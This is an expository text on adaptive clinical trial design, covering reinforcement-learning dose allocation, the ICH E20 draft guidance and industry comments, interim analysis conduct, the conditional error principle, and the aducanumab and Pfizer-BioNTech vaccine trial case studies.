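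*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) extended the training to simulators that can generate results but have no formula for the probability of those results. Both methods adjust the network by making small changes to its choices. *Active Inference with People* (2026) points out that this is awkward when the choice is between a few separate options. Clinical trials usually offer a few fixed doses or drugs, and researchers in that field have turned to reinforcement learning, in which the computer tries out choices in simulated trials and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards.

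Matsuura, Honda and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal adaptive allocation using deep reinforcement learning in a dose‐response study*, trained four policies, each with a different reward, for a 150-patient trial of a placebo and four doses. The first 50 patients were split evenly among the five options. For each later group of ten, the policy set the odds of receiving the placebo or each dose. Training used a million simulated trials, each with one of three curves relating dose to effect. The researchers then tested each policy 10,000 times in each of 16 scenarios.

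Each policy beat equal allocation at its own goal, sometimes at the expense of other goals. The policy rewarded for power was worse at finding the right dose. The policy rewarded for estimating the whole curve accurately did well on most measures but gave too many false positives, so the researchers had to lower the significance level of its final test from 0.025 to 0.0165. For another policy they lowered it only to 0.024, a change smaller than the Monte Carlo error of 10,000 repetitions.

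Two of the policies, including the one for the whole curve, did poorly when the effect rose steeply near the top dose, a shape that was missing from training. Adding that shape to training solved the problem without worsening performance on other shapes, but this fix only helps with shapes that somebody has thought of.

A more recent test involved finding a safe dose of a cancer drug. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained one network for trials with four, six, eight or ten doses. After every three patients, the network raised the dose, lowered it or kept it the same. The reward was 1 for ending with the right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and some versions subtracted 0.05 for each serious side effect.

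| Design | Right final answer | Serious side effects per trial | Patients on too high a dose | Wrongly stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard designs | 59–60% | 8.2–8.4 | 27–29% | 0.7–0.8% |
| Learned, with a penalty for side effects | 56–57% | 6.5–7.0 | 18–19% | 2.1–3.5% |
| Learned, without a penalty | 60–61% | 9.1–9.8 | 32–36% | 0.4–0.8% |

The learned policies did not clearly beat the standard designs. With the penalty, they harmed fewer patients than the standard designs but chose the right dose less often. Without it, they were about as accurate but harmed more patients. The size of the penalty reflects a judgement about how much harm to accept for a correct answer, so doctors and ethics committees should see it before the trial.

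Results also varied between training runs. Five networks that differed only in their random training seed found the right answer in 54% to 58% of trials. A sponsor therefore has to test the particular network it will use and can't rely on average results for the training method.

### Certifying a frozen policy

Once training ends and the network's weights (its internal numbers) are fixed, the policy is an ordinary adaptation rule, because the same history of doses and outcomes always leads to the same choice or the same odds. The sponsor can file the weights with the code and run the usual virtual trials. People can count the policy's errors in these trials even if they can't follow how the network reaches its choices, though that difficulty makes examples of single trials especially useful.

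Yang and colleagues suggest a more speculative use of proof by simulation, which is to calibrate trials in which a neural network sets the randomisation odds or decides when to stop. The method suits these trials because its bound holds for any rule, however the rule works internally. The number of unknown success rates limits the calculation far more than the network's complexity does, although a slow network makes every virtual trial take longer.

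A sponsor can also keep the most important decisions outside the network. In Yuan's design, a fixed statistical rule picks the final dose from the data, so reviewers can examine that rule separately. For a confirmatory trial, the sponsor could let the policy change the randomization odds at only one or two interim analyses and use a combination test, as ICH suggests for RAR in general. Simulation would then be needed mainly to estimate power and the benefit to patients.

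### Wrong simulators and policies that keep learning

If the simulator used for training is wrong, the policy may choose poor experiments. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Step-DAD* that the error affects training in two ways, because the same model generates the practice results and is used to score how informative they were. A wrong simulator is more serious in certification, because the reported error rate may then be false. If the sponsor uses the same simulator for both, certification can't reveal a mistake that training has built into the policy.

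The remedy is to test the frozen policy on patients unlike those it trained on. Yuan plans to do this with new numbers of doses, delayed outcomes and differently shaped curves, but the published results cover only trials like those in training. The tests should also cover time trends. The network of Foster and colleagues does not use the order of past results. This is correct if the quantity being studied stays constant, but it prevents the network from detecting a gradual change.

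Training methods can make a policy less sensitive to errors in the simulator. Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, tested policies on statistical models that differed from the training model. Policies performed better when the training algorithm combined several networks or randomly switched off parts of a network. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a method that chooses experiments for the worst case within a range of possible models. Both approaches still need the certification, because someone has to decide how wrong the simulator might be.

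Another response is to let the policy learn from the real data. Hedman and colleagues pause the experiment at chosen points, update the model with the results so far, and retrain the network for the remaining steps. They report better decisions than with a frozen policy, particularly when the real data differ from the simulated data. However, *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) warns that a simulator can remain wrong after researchers fit it to data, and that a strategy that updates on a new experiment can do worse than if the experiment had not been run.

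Retraining also weakens the certificate, because the network that chooses treatment for the later patients did not exist when the sponsor ran the tests. In principle, the sponsor could certify the whole procedure, with the retraining times, training code and seeds fixed in advance. But every virtual trial would then have to include its own retraining. If that took ten minutes per trial, 100,000 repetitions of a single scenario would take almost two years on one machine.

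A simpler arrangement is to allow retraining only at a planned interim analysis, keep the randomization odds fixed within each stage, and use the combination test to control the type I error rate. The earlier estimates of power and patient benefit would still describe the old policy, not the retrained one. Retraining the network whenever engineers are dissatisfied with its results would be an unplanned change, and simulation could not estimate the resulting error rate.

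## Writing the rules down for regulators

Before a confirmatory adaptive trial begins, the sponsor prepares a file that contains the simulation report and explains why the trial needs to adapt, what may change and who will decide. ICH's draft guideline, E20, lists the file's contents. The table applies the list in the FDA edition to the trial from earlier sections, whose planners expect a drug to raise the recovery rate from 50% to 65%.

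| What the sponsor states before enrolment | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Reason for adapting | Earlier trials left the size of the effect uncertain, and 60% recovery would still matter to patients |
| What may change | The number of patients; the trial may also stop for futility |
| Number and timing of looks | One, when 85 patients per arm have a final outcome |
| Anticipated rule | The interim difference in recoveries sets the final size, between 170 and 390 patients per arm |
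| Analysis methods | Combination test with both weights at 0.5 and a limit of 1.96; an estimate and confidence interval that allow for the change in size |
| Who decides | The IDMC recommends, and sponsor staff outside the trial team act on it |
| Who sees results by arm | The IDMC and the independent statisticians |
| Operating characteristics | Type I error, power and expected size, next to those of a fixed trial |

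Some entries need long explanations. The sponsor has to justify adapting by explaining why earlier trials did not settle the question. A sponsor planning several adaptations should also discuss whether to run another exploratory trial first. If the trial might narrow to patients with a particular genetic marker, the sponsor must define the estimand, the exact treatment effect the trial will measure, for every group it might study.

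The protocol describes the main features of the design. Details of how the IDMC works can go in its charter. The exact rule sometimes goes in a restricted document, so that nobody at the hospitals can infer the interim result from a new sample size.

### A sample-size rule as filed

The rule has to be exact enough for a stranger to apply. In the example, the rule could depend on how many more patients have recovered on the drug than on the control, out of 85 in each arm. Conditional power here assumes that later patients will show the same difference between arms as earlier ones.

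| Extra recoveries on the drug | Final patients per arm | Conditional power with 170 per arm | Conditional power at the chosen size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or fewer | Stop at 85 | Below 1% | – |
| 1 to 4 | 170 (minimum) | 1–6% | 1–6% |
| 5 to 9 | 390 (maximum) | 11–51% | 30–90% |
| 10 or 11 | 270 | 63–74% | 86–93% |
| 12 or more | 170 (minimum) | 83% or more | 83% or more |

The trial grows only when extra patients could change the outcome. If the drug arm has four more recoveries than the control arm, even the largest version of the trial would have only a 16% chance of success. With twelve more, the original size is probably enough. In the earlier example, 51 patients had recovered on the drug and 42 on the control, a difference of nine, so the rule sets the size at 390 patients per arm, which raises conditional power from 51% to 90%.

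The sponsor has to justify both the minimum and the maximum sample size. The minimum must provide enough patients to judge side effects, secondary outcomes and important subgroups, even if the main result is already clear. A larger maximum allows a smaller benefit to reach significance. With 170 patients per arm, the observed benefit must be about 10.5 percentage points, but with 390 it need only be about 7. The sponsor therefore has to argue that doctors would care about a benefit of 7 points, and that finding it justifies giving an unproven drug to more people.

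The sponsor also has to compare the design with alternatives. Approximate figures for this rule, assuming that the committee follows it, are:

| True recovery rate on the drug (control 50%) | Average total patients | Chance of a significant benefit | Same chance in a fixed trial of that average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 332 | 2.5% at most | 2.5% |
| 60% | 474 | 61% | 59% |
| 65% | 450 | 89% | 90% |

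Power alone is a weak reason to adapt, because a fixed trial with as many patients as the adaptive trial uses on average has just as much power. The sponsor does gain control over its spending, since it commits to the extra 440 patients only after seeing a reason to. If the drug is useless, the adaptive trial also uses slightly fewer patients than the 340 in the original fixed trial. A regulator could fairly ask whether these benefits are reason enough to adapt. For trials that measure survival, ICH itself points to the simpler option of planning a larger trial from the start, with a chance to stop early.

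### Rules that the committee may override

The word "anticipated" matters in E20 because the sponsor must always state a rule, but ICH prefers methods that let the committee depart from it.

In the example, the IDMC might reasonably keep the original sample size or stop the trial if the nine extra recoveries came with three cases of serious liver damage. The combination test would remain valid either way.

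The sponsor has to write the rule down even though the committee can override it, because without a rule nobody could calculate the power or expected size in the table above, and the IDMC would have nothing to agree to beforehand. Regulators can also check the committee's decisions against the rule, since the sponsor must report in its marketing application whether the committee followed it and explain any departure. When statisticians adjust the sample size using pooled data only, a written formula also makes it easier to believe that nobody looked at the results by arm first.

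Other methods guarantee a limit on errors only if the rule is followed strictly. Suppose the planners of the same trial want an ordinary pooled test at the end, with no fixed weights. That test is valid if they enlarge the trial only after nine or more extra recoveries. At nine, a useless drug has an 8.4% chance of passing at the original size and a 6.9% chance if the trial is enlarged to 390 per arm, so enlargement does not make a false positive more likely. At five, enlargement raises that chance from 2.3% to 3.5%. A committee that enlarged the trial at that point would lose the error guarantee, even if it had good reasons.

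The same choice arises with futility rules. If the trial must stop whenever Z at the halfway look is below 0.77 (roughly, fewer than five extra recoveries), some false positives can no longer happen, so the planners can lower the final limit from 1.96 to about 1.90 and keep the false positive rate within 2.5%. If the committee then lets such trials continue, the rate can reach 2.9%. ICH recommends non-binding futility rules because the decision to stop usually depends on safety and other outcomes as well as the main one.

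EFPIA, the European federation of drug companies, thinks this preference has a hidden drawback. In comments published in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) document *Overview of comments received* (2026), it argued that flexible rules may require such conservative statistics that the design loses the efficiency it was meant to provide. It also complained that routine discretion for the IDMC makes it unclear whether a design is truly pre-specified. In the futility example the loss of efficiency is small, since a limit of 1.96 instead of 1.90 requires about 4% more patients for the same power. The loss could be much larger in a design with many arms and many possible changes, where statisticians must allow for every choice the committee might make.

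In survival trials, overriding the rule can raise the type I error even with fixed weights. Many patients enrol before the interim look and die after it, so the committee may be able to partly predict the second-stage results from early signs such as shrinking tumours. One solution ICH offers is a rule that uses only the main outcome and allows no deviations. Another is to group patients by whether they enrolled before or after the look, and to set the length of follow-up or number of deaths for each group in advance.

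### Exploratory trials

Exploratory trials may follow general principles instead of an exact rule. ICH gives the example of a dose-finding trial in which doctors weigh a model's recommended dose against side effects too mild to be included in the model. In exploratory trials, the sponsor's own specialists may also take part in interim decisions, a practice ICH strongly discourages in confirmatory trials.

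This latitude depends on the trial's purpose, which the sponsor has to settle early. ICH wants all its principles to apply to any trial that may later be used to confirm that a drug works, so a sponsor can't run a trial loosely, see a good result and then offer it as confirmation. EFPIA asked ICH to delete the passage on exploratory trials because it feared that regulators would hold those trials to the confirmatory standard.

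### Randomisation that responds to results, and complex designs

ICH does not rule out RAR in confirmatory trials, but in its draft it is more cautious about RAR than about stopping early. Its main concern is the time trend described earlier. It also raises a problem that error rates do not capture. A rule that assigns patients based on effectiveness alone may give few of them a drug that is slightly less effective but much safer, which may leave too little evidence to recommend that drug.

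A sponsor who proposes RAR must specify the exact procedure, show that the analysis controls type I error, and discuss how likely background care is to change during the trial. The randomization odds must also update without the sponsor's involvement. ICH discourages rules with no randomness, such as repeating a treatment after each success and switching after each failure. The same objection would apply to the plain Gittins and Whittle index rules.

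ICH prefers few, simple adaptations in confirmatory trials because adaptations can add uncertainty, some much more than others. A single planned look at the data, with a stopping rule and an independent data monitoring committee, may add very little. Allowing changes to the dose, population and sample size may add a lot, because regulators would struggle to tell whether a difference between stages came from the drug, the new patients or doctors' reactions to the changes. Combining several trials into one also removes the pause between them, when developers would normally study the results and reconsider their plans.

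Petavy and Rantell (2025) reported in *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design* that the working group of regulators who wrote the draft agreed readily on the main types of adaptation, including changes to allocation. The group had more trouble deciding whether sponsors should break a research question into simpler trials or could propose a design of any complexity. EFPIA accepted the general advice but warned against reading it as a limit on the number of interim looks, since a good group sequential trial may have four or five.

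The draft also leaves out platform trials and basket trials (which test one drug in several diseases). Several commenters asked for them to be included. The FDA covers such designs in separate draft guidance on master protocols, which it revised in 2026 to add a section on basket trials, according to RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*.

### How the guidance changed

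In October 2007 the EMA published a wary reflection paper on confirmatory trials with adaptive designs. The agency saw a conflict between claiming to confirm an answer and asking to change the question halfway, and it warned sponsors not to use adaptation to avoid careful planning. It required control of type I error, sound estimates and confidence intervals, and a planned check that results from before and after the change were consistent. E20 still contains all of these requirements and describes the same conflict as a "tension".

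The FDA's first draft guidance on adaptive drug trials, issued in February 2010, sorted designs into two classes. Group sequential designs and changes based on pooled data were "generally well-understood". Response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), interim dose selection and sample-size changes based on the apparent effect were "less well-understood", and the agency advised caution about using them in trials meant to establish that a drug works. The classes helped sponsors see where to expect resistance, but also gave them a reason to avoid anything in the second class. The FDA never finalised this draft.

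The FDA's device centre was more receptive. Its 2016 guidance encouraged sponsors to consider adaptive designs, and treated changes made without knowing the results for each treatment arm as low-risk. The centre had issued guidance on Bayesian trials in 2010, partly because a new device is often a modified version of one that doctors have already studied, so the earlier data can inform the new trial.

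For drugs, the FDA started again with a new draft in 2018 and issued the final guidance on 29 November 2019. The new guidance replaced the two classes with principles for every adaptive design, covering planning, erroneous conclusions, estimation and trial conduct. The final text was nearly identical to the 2018 draft, as Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported, but it had more on Bayesian designs and allowed more flexibility in planning. It also acknowledged that a monitoring committee's recommendations might deviate from the anticipated algorithm.

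E20 keeps those four principles and adds a fifth, that the trial must make sense within the drug's whole development programme. It is more open than the positions of 2007 and 2010, since no type of adaptation is suspect merely because of its name. But sponsors lost the assurance that came with the "well-understood" label. EFPIA complained that the new draft appears to treat every adaptive design as if it were not well understood, and asked ICH to state that group sequential designs, futility looks and standard sample-size adjustments are generally acceptable.

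### Bayesian methods

In E20, only the section on Bayesian methods has a footnote warning that it is "not fully harmonized". Regulators have little difficulty with designs that use Bayesian calculations only to guide changes during the trial. A sponsor might, for example, stop for futility if the predicted probability of success is low, but use an ordinary test for the final analysis. ICH applies the same standards to that trial as to any other.

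The harder case is a trial whose conclusion rests on a posterior probability, especially if the prior contains data from elsewhere. With no outside data, a prior that favours no effect size and a single final analysis, requiring a 97.5% posterior probability of benefit is practically the same as using a 2.5% test. Borrowed data change this. Suppose an earlier trial of 100 patients gave a Z of 1.5 in the drug's favour, and the sponsor counts those patients fully in the analysis of a new trial of 400. The combined result passes if

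(0.5 × 1.5 + Z) / √1.25 > 1.96,

where Z comes from the new trial alone and 0.5 is the square root of 100/400. The new Z then has to exceed only 1.44. If the drug is useless and the earlier result was luck, the new trial passes it 7.5% of the time.

EFPIA argues that this figure is misleading because the earlier patients' data are real evidence, and a rule that forced the rate back to 2.5% would cancel the benefit of including them. It proposes judging the error rate of the whole procedure, including the trial that produced the borrowed data. The example meets the 2.5% limit by that measure, but only if the sponsor would have counted the earlier trial whatever its result. If the sponsor borrows only from favourable trials, the error rate for the whole procedure is about 3.4%, and higher still if there are several earlier trials to choose from.

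This is the best argument for ICH's demands in such cases. The sponsor has to list every relevant source of outside data, including those it rejected, and say why. ICH generally expects data on individual patients instead of published averages, and EFPIA says this would exclude most attempts at borrowing. The sponsor also has to explain the most it will borrow, what disagreement between old and new data would make it stop borrowing, and what the new trial shows by itself.

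In January 2026 the FDA issued a separate draft on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products. It covers trials in which a Bayesian analysis supports the main conclusion. Sponsors can still set the posterior threshold so that the type I error stays within the usual limit. The draft also allows other standards of success, agreed with the agency beforehand, when a trial draws on outside information and the usual error rate is a poor guide. This brings the FDA's approach to drugs closer to the one its device centre took in 2010, and gives American sponsors more guidance than the unsettled section of E20 does.

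### Which designs should have to justify themselves

Eglovitch reported that the EMA received 22 comments on E20. The sharpest dispute was over whether sponsors should have to justify using an adaptive design at all. EFPIA and EFSPI, the European federation of drug-industry statisticians, replied that sponsors should have to justify every design, adaptive or not. A sponsor that plans no interim analysis would then have to explain why it is willing to keep treating patients with a drug that may already have failed.

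The arithmetic supports them on futility. The fixed version of the example, with 340 patients, could include one non-binding look at the halfway point that stops the trial if the drug group has had no more recoveries than the control group. If the drug is useless, the trial stops early 53% of the time and enrols 90 fewer patients on average. If the drug has the planned effect, the look reduces power by about 0.4 percentage points. There seems little reason to ask for more explanation from a sponsor who includes this look than from one who leaves it out.

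Part of EFPIA's submission opens with the same words as comments from Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs Bayesian adaptive trials and has a commercial interest in lighter requirements. That interest does not affect the calculation above.

The regulators' case rests on problems that no one can detect. If interim results leak, for example, doctors may enrol different patients or assess them differently, in ways that statisticians cannot correct. ICH also cites the thinner safety data and the statistical pitfalls described earlier. A fixed trial can waste time and patients, but it leaves regulators with fewer hidden problems to look for.

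These reasons are convincing for a trial that changes its dose and population midway, but much less so for one with a single interim check for futility. The draft's own description of simple stopping rules as adding minimal uncertainty partly supports this distinction, yet the draft calls for a clear and compelling justification in every case. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations suggested making the comparison with other designs proportionate to the scale and impact of the adaptation. That would address most of the industry's complaint and keep the scrutiny on riskier adaptations.

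Some commenters wanted less paperwork, but a network for children's trials asked for numerical standards for simulation and bias, and explicit criteria for when a committee may depart from a rule. In another comment, the network called the existing text rather qualitative but warned that numerical standards could be impractical in daily use.

### Where the draft stands

In May 2026 the FDA still listed E20 as a draft "not for implementation". ICH's Assembly met in Prague on 17 and 18 November. The notice in GMP Publishing's *ICH* names a guideline on the stability of drug products among those adopted and does not mention E20. No final text had been published by the middle of 2026, so the changes that industry asked for remained proposals, and the FDA's 2019 guidance and the EMA's 2007 paper stayed in force.

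Even a final E20 would be guidance, not law. The FDA lets sponsors use another approach if it satisfies the relevant statutes and regulations. European rules are slightly firmer, since companies applying to sell a drug "shall also take into account" the scientific guidelines, under the directive quoted in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch). Sponsors in either region can depart from the guidance, but they would be wise to get the regulator's view before enrolling anyone, while the design can still change without raising doubts about the results.

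## Running the trial and handling departures from the plan

Once patients start to enrol, the people running the trial have to apply the filed rules without learning more about the results than their jobs require. This is hardest around an interim analysis.

### From data lock to decision

In the running example, the interim analysis is due when 85 patients in each arm have a final outcome. Data managers first chase missing forms and query implausible values, then lock the interim database so that nobody can change it. The FDA edition of ICH's draft suggests sponsors may require this lock. One corrected record can change the size of the trial, because under the filed rule nine extra recoveries on the drug lead to 390 patients per arm, while ten lead to 270.

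The data managers do not know which patients are in which arm. They send the locked data to the independent statisticians, who also receive the treatment codes and calculate the results by arm. ICH advises that these statisticians be external to the sponsor, do no other work on the trial and not be members of the IDMC.

The IDMC usually meets in two parts. Sponsor staff may attend the open session, which covers topics such as enrolment and data quality, with data pooled across all arms. Only the committee and the independent statisticians attend the closed session, where they discuss benefits and side effects by arm, compare the results with the rule and agree on a recommendation. They keep separate minutes of the closed session, and the sponsor submits the minutes of both sessions to regulators after the trial.

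The committee then gives the sponsor's designated staff its recommendation, such as enrolling 390 patients per arm, without the figures behind it. If a sponsor wants its staff to see more, it has to give a compelling reason beforehand and limit access to a few people.

Interim analyses take time. In two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the interim analysis used data up to 26 December 2018, but the sponsor did not announce the outcome until 21 March 2019. Doctors kept treating and assessing patients during those 12 weeks, and the extra data later became the basis of a dispute.

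### How an adaptation can reveal the result

A change to the trial can reveal the figures the committee kept secret. Suppose the rule in the example set the sample size at the number that gave 90% conditional power. The new target would be about 390 patients per arm if the drug were ahead by nine recoveries, 305 if it were ahead by ten and 245 if it were ahead by eleven. A doctor who knew the formula could work out the interim result from the target.

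The filed rule is coarser and reveals less. Someone who sees a target of 390 can infer only that the drug is ahead by five to nine recoveries. A target of 170 is even more ambiguous, because the lead could be one to four, or twelve or more. The coarser rule is also somewhat less efficient, since the trial will often be larger or smaller than the interim result calls for.

It also helps to keep the exact rule in a restricted document, such as a confidential appendix to the IDMC's charter. Hospitals might be told only that the trial has not yet reached its target, or be given a target for their own site. This secrecy has limits, because factories may need to make more of the drug and sites need enough to treat their patients. In unblinded trials, doctors know what each of their own patients is taking, but the sponsor can still withhold the totals for each arm.

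The sponsor also has to plan how it will control and record access to each arm's results. A detailed log lets regulators check afterwards whether anyone opened a file too early, but not whether someone entitled to see the results told a colleague about them.

### Overriding, breaking and improvising

How much harm a departure does depends on what the original statistics assumed.

| Departure | Example | Effect on type I error |
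|---|---|---|
| Overriding a non-binding rule | The rule says 390 patients per arm, but the IDMC keeps the trial at 170 because of liver damage | Stays within the limit |
| Breaking a binding rule | The trial continues after a result that required it to stop | May exceed the limit |
| Making an unplanned change | The IDMC sees the results and proposes enlarging a trial that had no rule for doing so | Unknown, unless statisticians use a method designed for such changes |

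An override can still reduce power or make the estimate less accurate.

A broken binding rule is hard to repair afterwards. In the earlier example, the planners lowered the final limit from 1.96 to 1.90 because the trial had to stop if the halfway result was poor. If the committee continues despite a poor result, the sponsor might offer to go back to 1.96. But a useless drug could then pass either by exceeding 1.90 after a good halfway result or by exceeding 1.96 after a poor one. Its overall chance of passing would be about 2.8%, still above the permitted 2.5%.

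### The conditional error principle

The statisticians Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer found a way to make some unplanned changes without raising the type I error rate. They published it for group sequential trials in 2001 and extended it in 2004 to changes at any time during a trial.

When researchers change a trial partway through, statisticians calculate the conditional error. This is the probability, given the data so far, that the original trial would end in a significant result if the drug did nothing. Averaged over all possible interim results, it equals the original type I error of 2.5%. The researchers may therefore replace the rest of the trial with a new design, as long as the new design's probability of a false positive is no higher than the conditional error.

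Suppose the sponsor in the running example had planned a fixed trial of 170 patients per arm with an ordinary test. Halfway through, the IDMC sees the results and wants to change the rest of the trial. The original test would succeed if (Z1 + Z2)/√2 exceeded 1.96, where Z1 comes from the first half and Z2 from the second, so the conditional error is 1 − Φ(2.77 − Z1).

| Extra recoveries on the drug at halfway | Conditional error | Z needed from the new patients |
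|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 2.77 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.00 |
| 9 | 8.4% | 1.38 |
| 12 | 18% | 0.90 |

With nine extra recoveries, the committee could recommend 305 new patients per arm instead of 85 and test them alone at the 8.4% level. In the earlier example, those patients gave a Z of 2.03, which passes easily. For a simple change of size, this calculation is the same as a combination test with equal weights. Planners must choose a combination test before the trial, but they can apply the conditional error principle to an ordinary test that nobody expected to modify. The committee could also add another interim look, provided the new plan's total chance of a false positive stays within 8.4%.

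The statisticians must fix the new test before any new results arrive. They also need an original plan exact enough to calculate the conditional error, and they must account for everything that influenced the change, including early signs from patients whose final outcomes are not yet known. The principle cannot help a trial that continued after a binding futility rule required it to stop, because its conditional error is zero and no later result can count as significant.

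A valid calculation controls only the risk of a false positive. The ordinary estimate of the drug's effect can still be biased, because the interim result influenced how many patients joined later. The principle also does not let researchers use the trial to answer a different question. If they switch the main outcome halfway from survival to tumour shrinkage, a significant result is evidence that the drug affects at least one of the two, but it does not show that patients live longer.

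### Aducanumab: a futility stop and its reversal

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015, its developer, Biogen, began two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 78 weeks. The main outcome was a score of memory and everyday functioning, on which higher numbers mean worse impairment.

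The plan included a futility analysis once enough time had passed for about half the patients to finish. Both trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in each trial. The statisticians calculated conditional power by assuming that future patients in either trial would show the average effect seen so far across both. The IDMC could also consider other data rather than apply the rule mechanically.

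At the analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE but 15% more in ENGAGE. Averaging the two results hid this disagreement, and the trials met the futility criteria. The IDMC recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019. If the statisticians had used each trial's own effect, conditional power for the high dose would have been 59% in EMERGE and zero in ENGAGE, and the trials would have continued.

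An amendment had also weakened the assumption that the effect would stay constant. In 2017 Biogen raised the high dose from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, about two-thirds of the patients. It based the change on safety data from another study, not on these trials' own results. But later patients could now get more of the drug than earlier ones, and nobody adjusted the futility rule to allow for this.

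Data collected before the announcement gave a different picture of EMERGE:

| Trial | Average worsening on placebo | Average worsening on the high dose | Difference (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | 1.74 | 1.35 | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | 0.012 |
| ENGAGE | 1.56 | 1.59 | +0.03 (−0.26 to +0.33) | 0.83 |

In June 2019, Biogen and the FDA agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility. They set up a working group to find out why the trials' results differed. In October, Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* called this a surprising reversal.

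On 4 November 2019, Biogen filed an addendum to its analysis plan that excluded data collected after 20 March. The exclusion was reasonable because the announcement might have affected those data. But Biogen and the FDA had been discussing results by arm since June, so Biogen wrote the addendum with knowledge of the results. Filing it before the final database lock was therefore less reassuring than it would normally be.

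Overriding the futility stop was a smaller statistical problem than deciding what to conclude from two trials that disagreed. The planners had not relaxed the final test in exchange for the futility rule, and Biogen kept the original analysis method. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of two independent trials wrongly shows a benefit at the 2.5% level is nearly 5%, compared with about 1 in 1,600 that both do. Averaging the two high-dose results, weighted by their precision, gives a difference of −0.17 (95% confidence interval about −0.38 to +0.04), which is compatible with a small benefit or none.

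Biogen's explanation was that fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full high dose, because more of them had enrolled before the amendment. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes a later analysis in which the ENGAGE patients with the most exposure did about as well as those in EMERGE. But patients who tolerate every dose may differ from those who do not, so randomisation no longer protects this comparison. The difference in exposure was also modest. In EMERGE, 29% of patients received all 14 possible doses at 10 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

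The FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether to approve the drug. The clinical reviewer found EMERGE exceptionally persuasive, partly because the high dose also did better on three secondary measures, and the clinical pharmacology team also supported approval. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, opposed it, arguing that exploratory analyses could not replace ENGAGE's planned result. Massie also suggested that EMERGE might have succeeded because later placebo patients declined unusually fast. The clinical reviewer replied that the estimated benefit was almost the same before and after the amendment, at 0.35 and 0.38 points.

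In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisory committee whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain, largely because EMERGE's results conflicted with ENGAGE's, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021), a letter to the committee's chair from the director of the FDA's neuroscience office.

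In April 2021, an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback on standard approval. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it affects a surrogate, a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit. It had not asked the advisers about this route. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported that most senior officials supported it at a meeting on 26 April, but that Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, objected that the evidence was insufficient. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June because it reduced amyloid.

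Both trials produced strong evidence that aducanumab cleared plaques. But in ENGAGE, patients on the high dose lost amyloid and still did not decline more slowly than those on placebo. The approval therefore left open whether the drug slows decline, which the trials were designed to find out, and the FDA required another trial to settle it. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (Emerson, 2022), a biostatistician stressed that the agency had acted against both its own statistics office and its advisers.

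Three advisers resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 without completing the required trial.

### The vaccine trial that dropped its first look

Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of a COVID-19 vaccine involved a much simpler departure. Its 2020 protocol scheduled interim analyses after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases of the disease, and a final analysis after 164. The vaccine would succeed at an interim analysis if there was more than a 99.5% posterior probability that its efficacy (the proportional reduction in the rate of disease) exceeded 30%. At the first analysis, that required no more than six of the 32 cases to be in the vaccine arm.

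Some scientists objected publicly that 32 cases were too few for a first interim analysis. On 9 November 2020 the companies announced that, after discussion with the FDA, they had decided to drop that analysis and do the first one at 62 cases or more. By the time the talks ended, there were 94 cases. The monitoring committee analysed all of them and found efficacy above 90%. Four of the 94 cases were in the vaccine arm, while the protocol would have allowed up to 25 at 92 cases. The final analysis found efficacy of 95%, with eight of 170 cases in the vaccine arm.

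Dropping a look removes one chance to succeed by luck, so it cannot increase the type I error if the people who drop it do not know the results and leave the other limits unchanged. If the vaccine's true efficacy had been exactly 30%, it would have had about a 0.6% chance of passing at 32 cases. The same reasoning would not have applied to adding a look, or to dropping one after seeing that it would go badly.

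The timing still caused suspicion. A Pfizer executive told the news site STAT that the companies had stopped testing stored samples during the talks, so the official count did not rise while they negotiated. The announcement came six days after the US presidential election, and Donald Trump accused the FDA of holding the vaccine back. Under the original plan, the result would probably have come in October. That probably would not have brought authorisation forward, because FDA guidance that month asked for a median of two months' safety follow-up, which the trial did not reach until November. Access records can show whether the companies knew how the cases were split, which is the statistical question, but not what their motives were.

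### Recording and judging departures

The reporting guideline from Dimairo and colleagues requires researchers to distinguish planned adaptations from unplanned changes. A published report should describe the planned adaptations, the criteria for making them and the decisions the researchers actually made. It should also list any important unplanned changes, including changes to the outcomes, and give reasons for each. It should include the interim results, the steps taken to keep them confidential and access to the statistical analysis plan.

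For a marketing application, ICH asks sponsors to give regulators a fuller account, with the actual dates of the interim analyses, the date the sponsor first saw results by arm and any known breaches of confidentiality. The sponsor also has to explain any departure from the anticipated rule and how it might affect the result.

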